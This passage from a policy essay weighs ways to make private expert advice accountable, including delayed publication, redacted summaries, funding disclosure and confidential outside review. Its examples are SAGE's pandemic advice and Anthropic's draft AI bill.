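Delayed publication also gives people the content, and lets them compare the advice with what happened later. If the delay is too short, officials may stop asking awkward questions in writing, but if it is too long, the advice comes out when nobody can change the decision. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay suits historians. SAGE's three-week delay in the autumn of 2020 allowed an opposition party to use the advice, but its four-month delay that spring was too long to help anyone challenge the timing of the first lockdown.

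Tying publication to the decision is therefore better than setting a fixed number of days. When a congressional office introduces a bill, it could publish any outside draft it used, leaving months for amendments. An agency could do the same when it proposes a regulation. In an emergency, the government may act the day after it receives advice, so publication would have to follow within days. This rule would miss drafts that an office read and rejected, including ones that changed its view of what was reasonable, so it also needs a final deadline for advice that led to no action.

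If a few passages are dangerous or commercially sensitive, they can go in a restricted annex and a summary can be published, so the whole document doesn't have to stay secret. But whoever writes the summary or chooses the redactions can mislead readers. In May 2020 the government released a paper by SAGE's behavioural subgroup with large sections blacked out. The Guardian reported that some of its authors were furious because the missing text included their criticism of possible government policies. They could complain because they knew what was missing, but a research group bound by a confidentiality agreement might not be able to.

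Anthropic's public framework was in effect a summary of its private bill, and by the company's own account the two differed on state laws. METR found a milder mismatch between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Readers therefore have much more reason to trust a summary if someone other than its author has read both it and the full document and can say publicly whether the summary is fair. Anthropic's draft bill did not obviously need a restricted annex, because it contained legal wording, and the objections to publishing instructions for evading chip controls or attacking a cloud company would not apply to it.

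Anthropic's draft also shows the limits of a funding statement. Readers can learn from such a statement which interests might have biased the advice, and it is easy to provide, though an organisation can lose donors who want privacy. But everyone who received the draft knew that Anthropic would have to obey the resulting law, and knowing this did not show them which clause was too broad. It may even have made the argument worse. Hashim reads the draft as business interests winning out over safety, while Amodei asked critics not to dismiss the company's views automatically, since it has practical experience of training and releasing models.

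A disclosure statement would be more useful from a think tank, whose interests are harder to guess from its name. Experiments on disclosing conflicts of interest have had mixed results, so the best argument for disclosure is that it lets an official decide whom else to consult. SAGE's early problems had little to do with funding.

The last remedy, for advice that has to remain private, is confidential review by a second expert, which is meant to catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. It takes time and money, adds another person who might leak the document, and works badly if the reviewer shares the author's assumptions. Dozens of experts took part in SAGE's work, for example, and MPs still found groupthink. A useful reviewer would come from outside the author's circle and have the explicit job of finding fault.

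Judging by Anthropic's draft, such a review could be quick. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, and Calvin both published their main objections within three days of seeing the text. Either could presumably have done the same in confidence for a modest fee. Anthropic conceded the point about state laws almost at once, but it has not conceded the one about courts, where the critics want something the company opposes.

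A private reviewer cannot make an author take such a criticism seriously. Google, for instance, quietly rejected the most important part of the confidential advice it received on Project Nimbus. A research group that commissions a review of its own memo could ignore the result just as freely. The reviewer's comments should therefore go to both the memo's author and the official who receives it.
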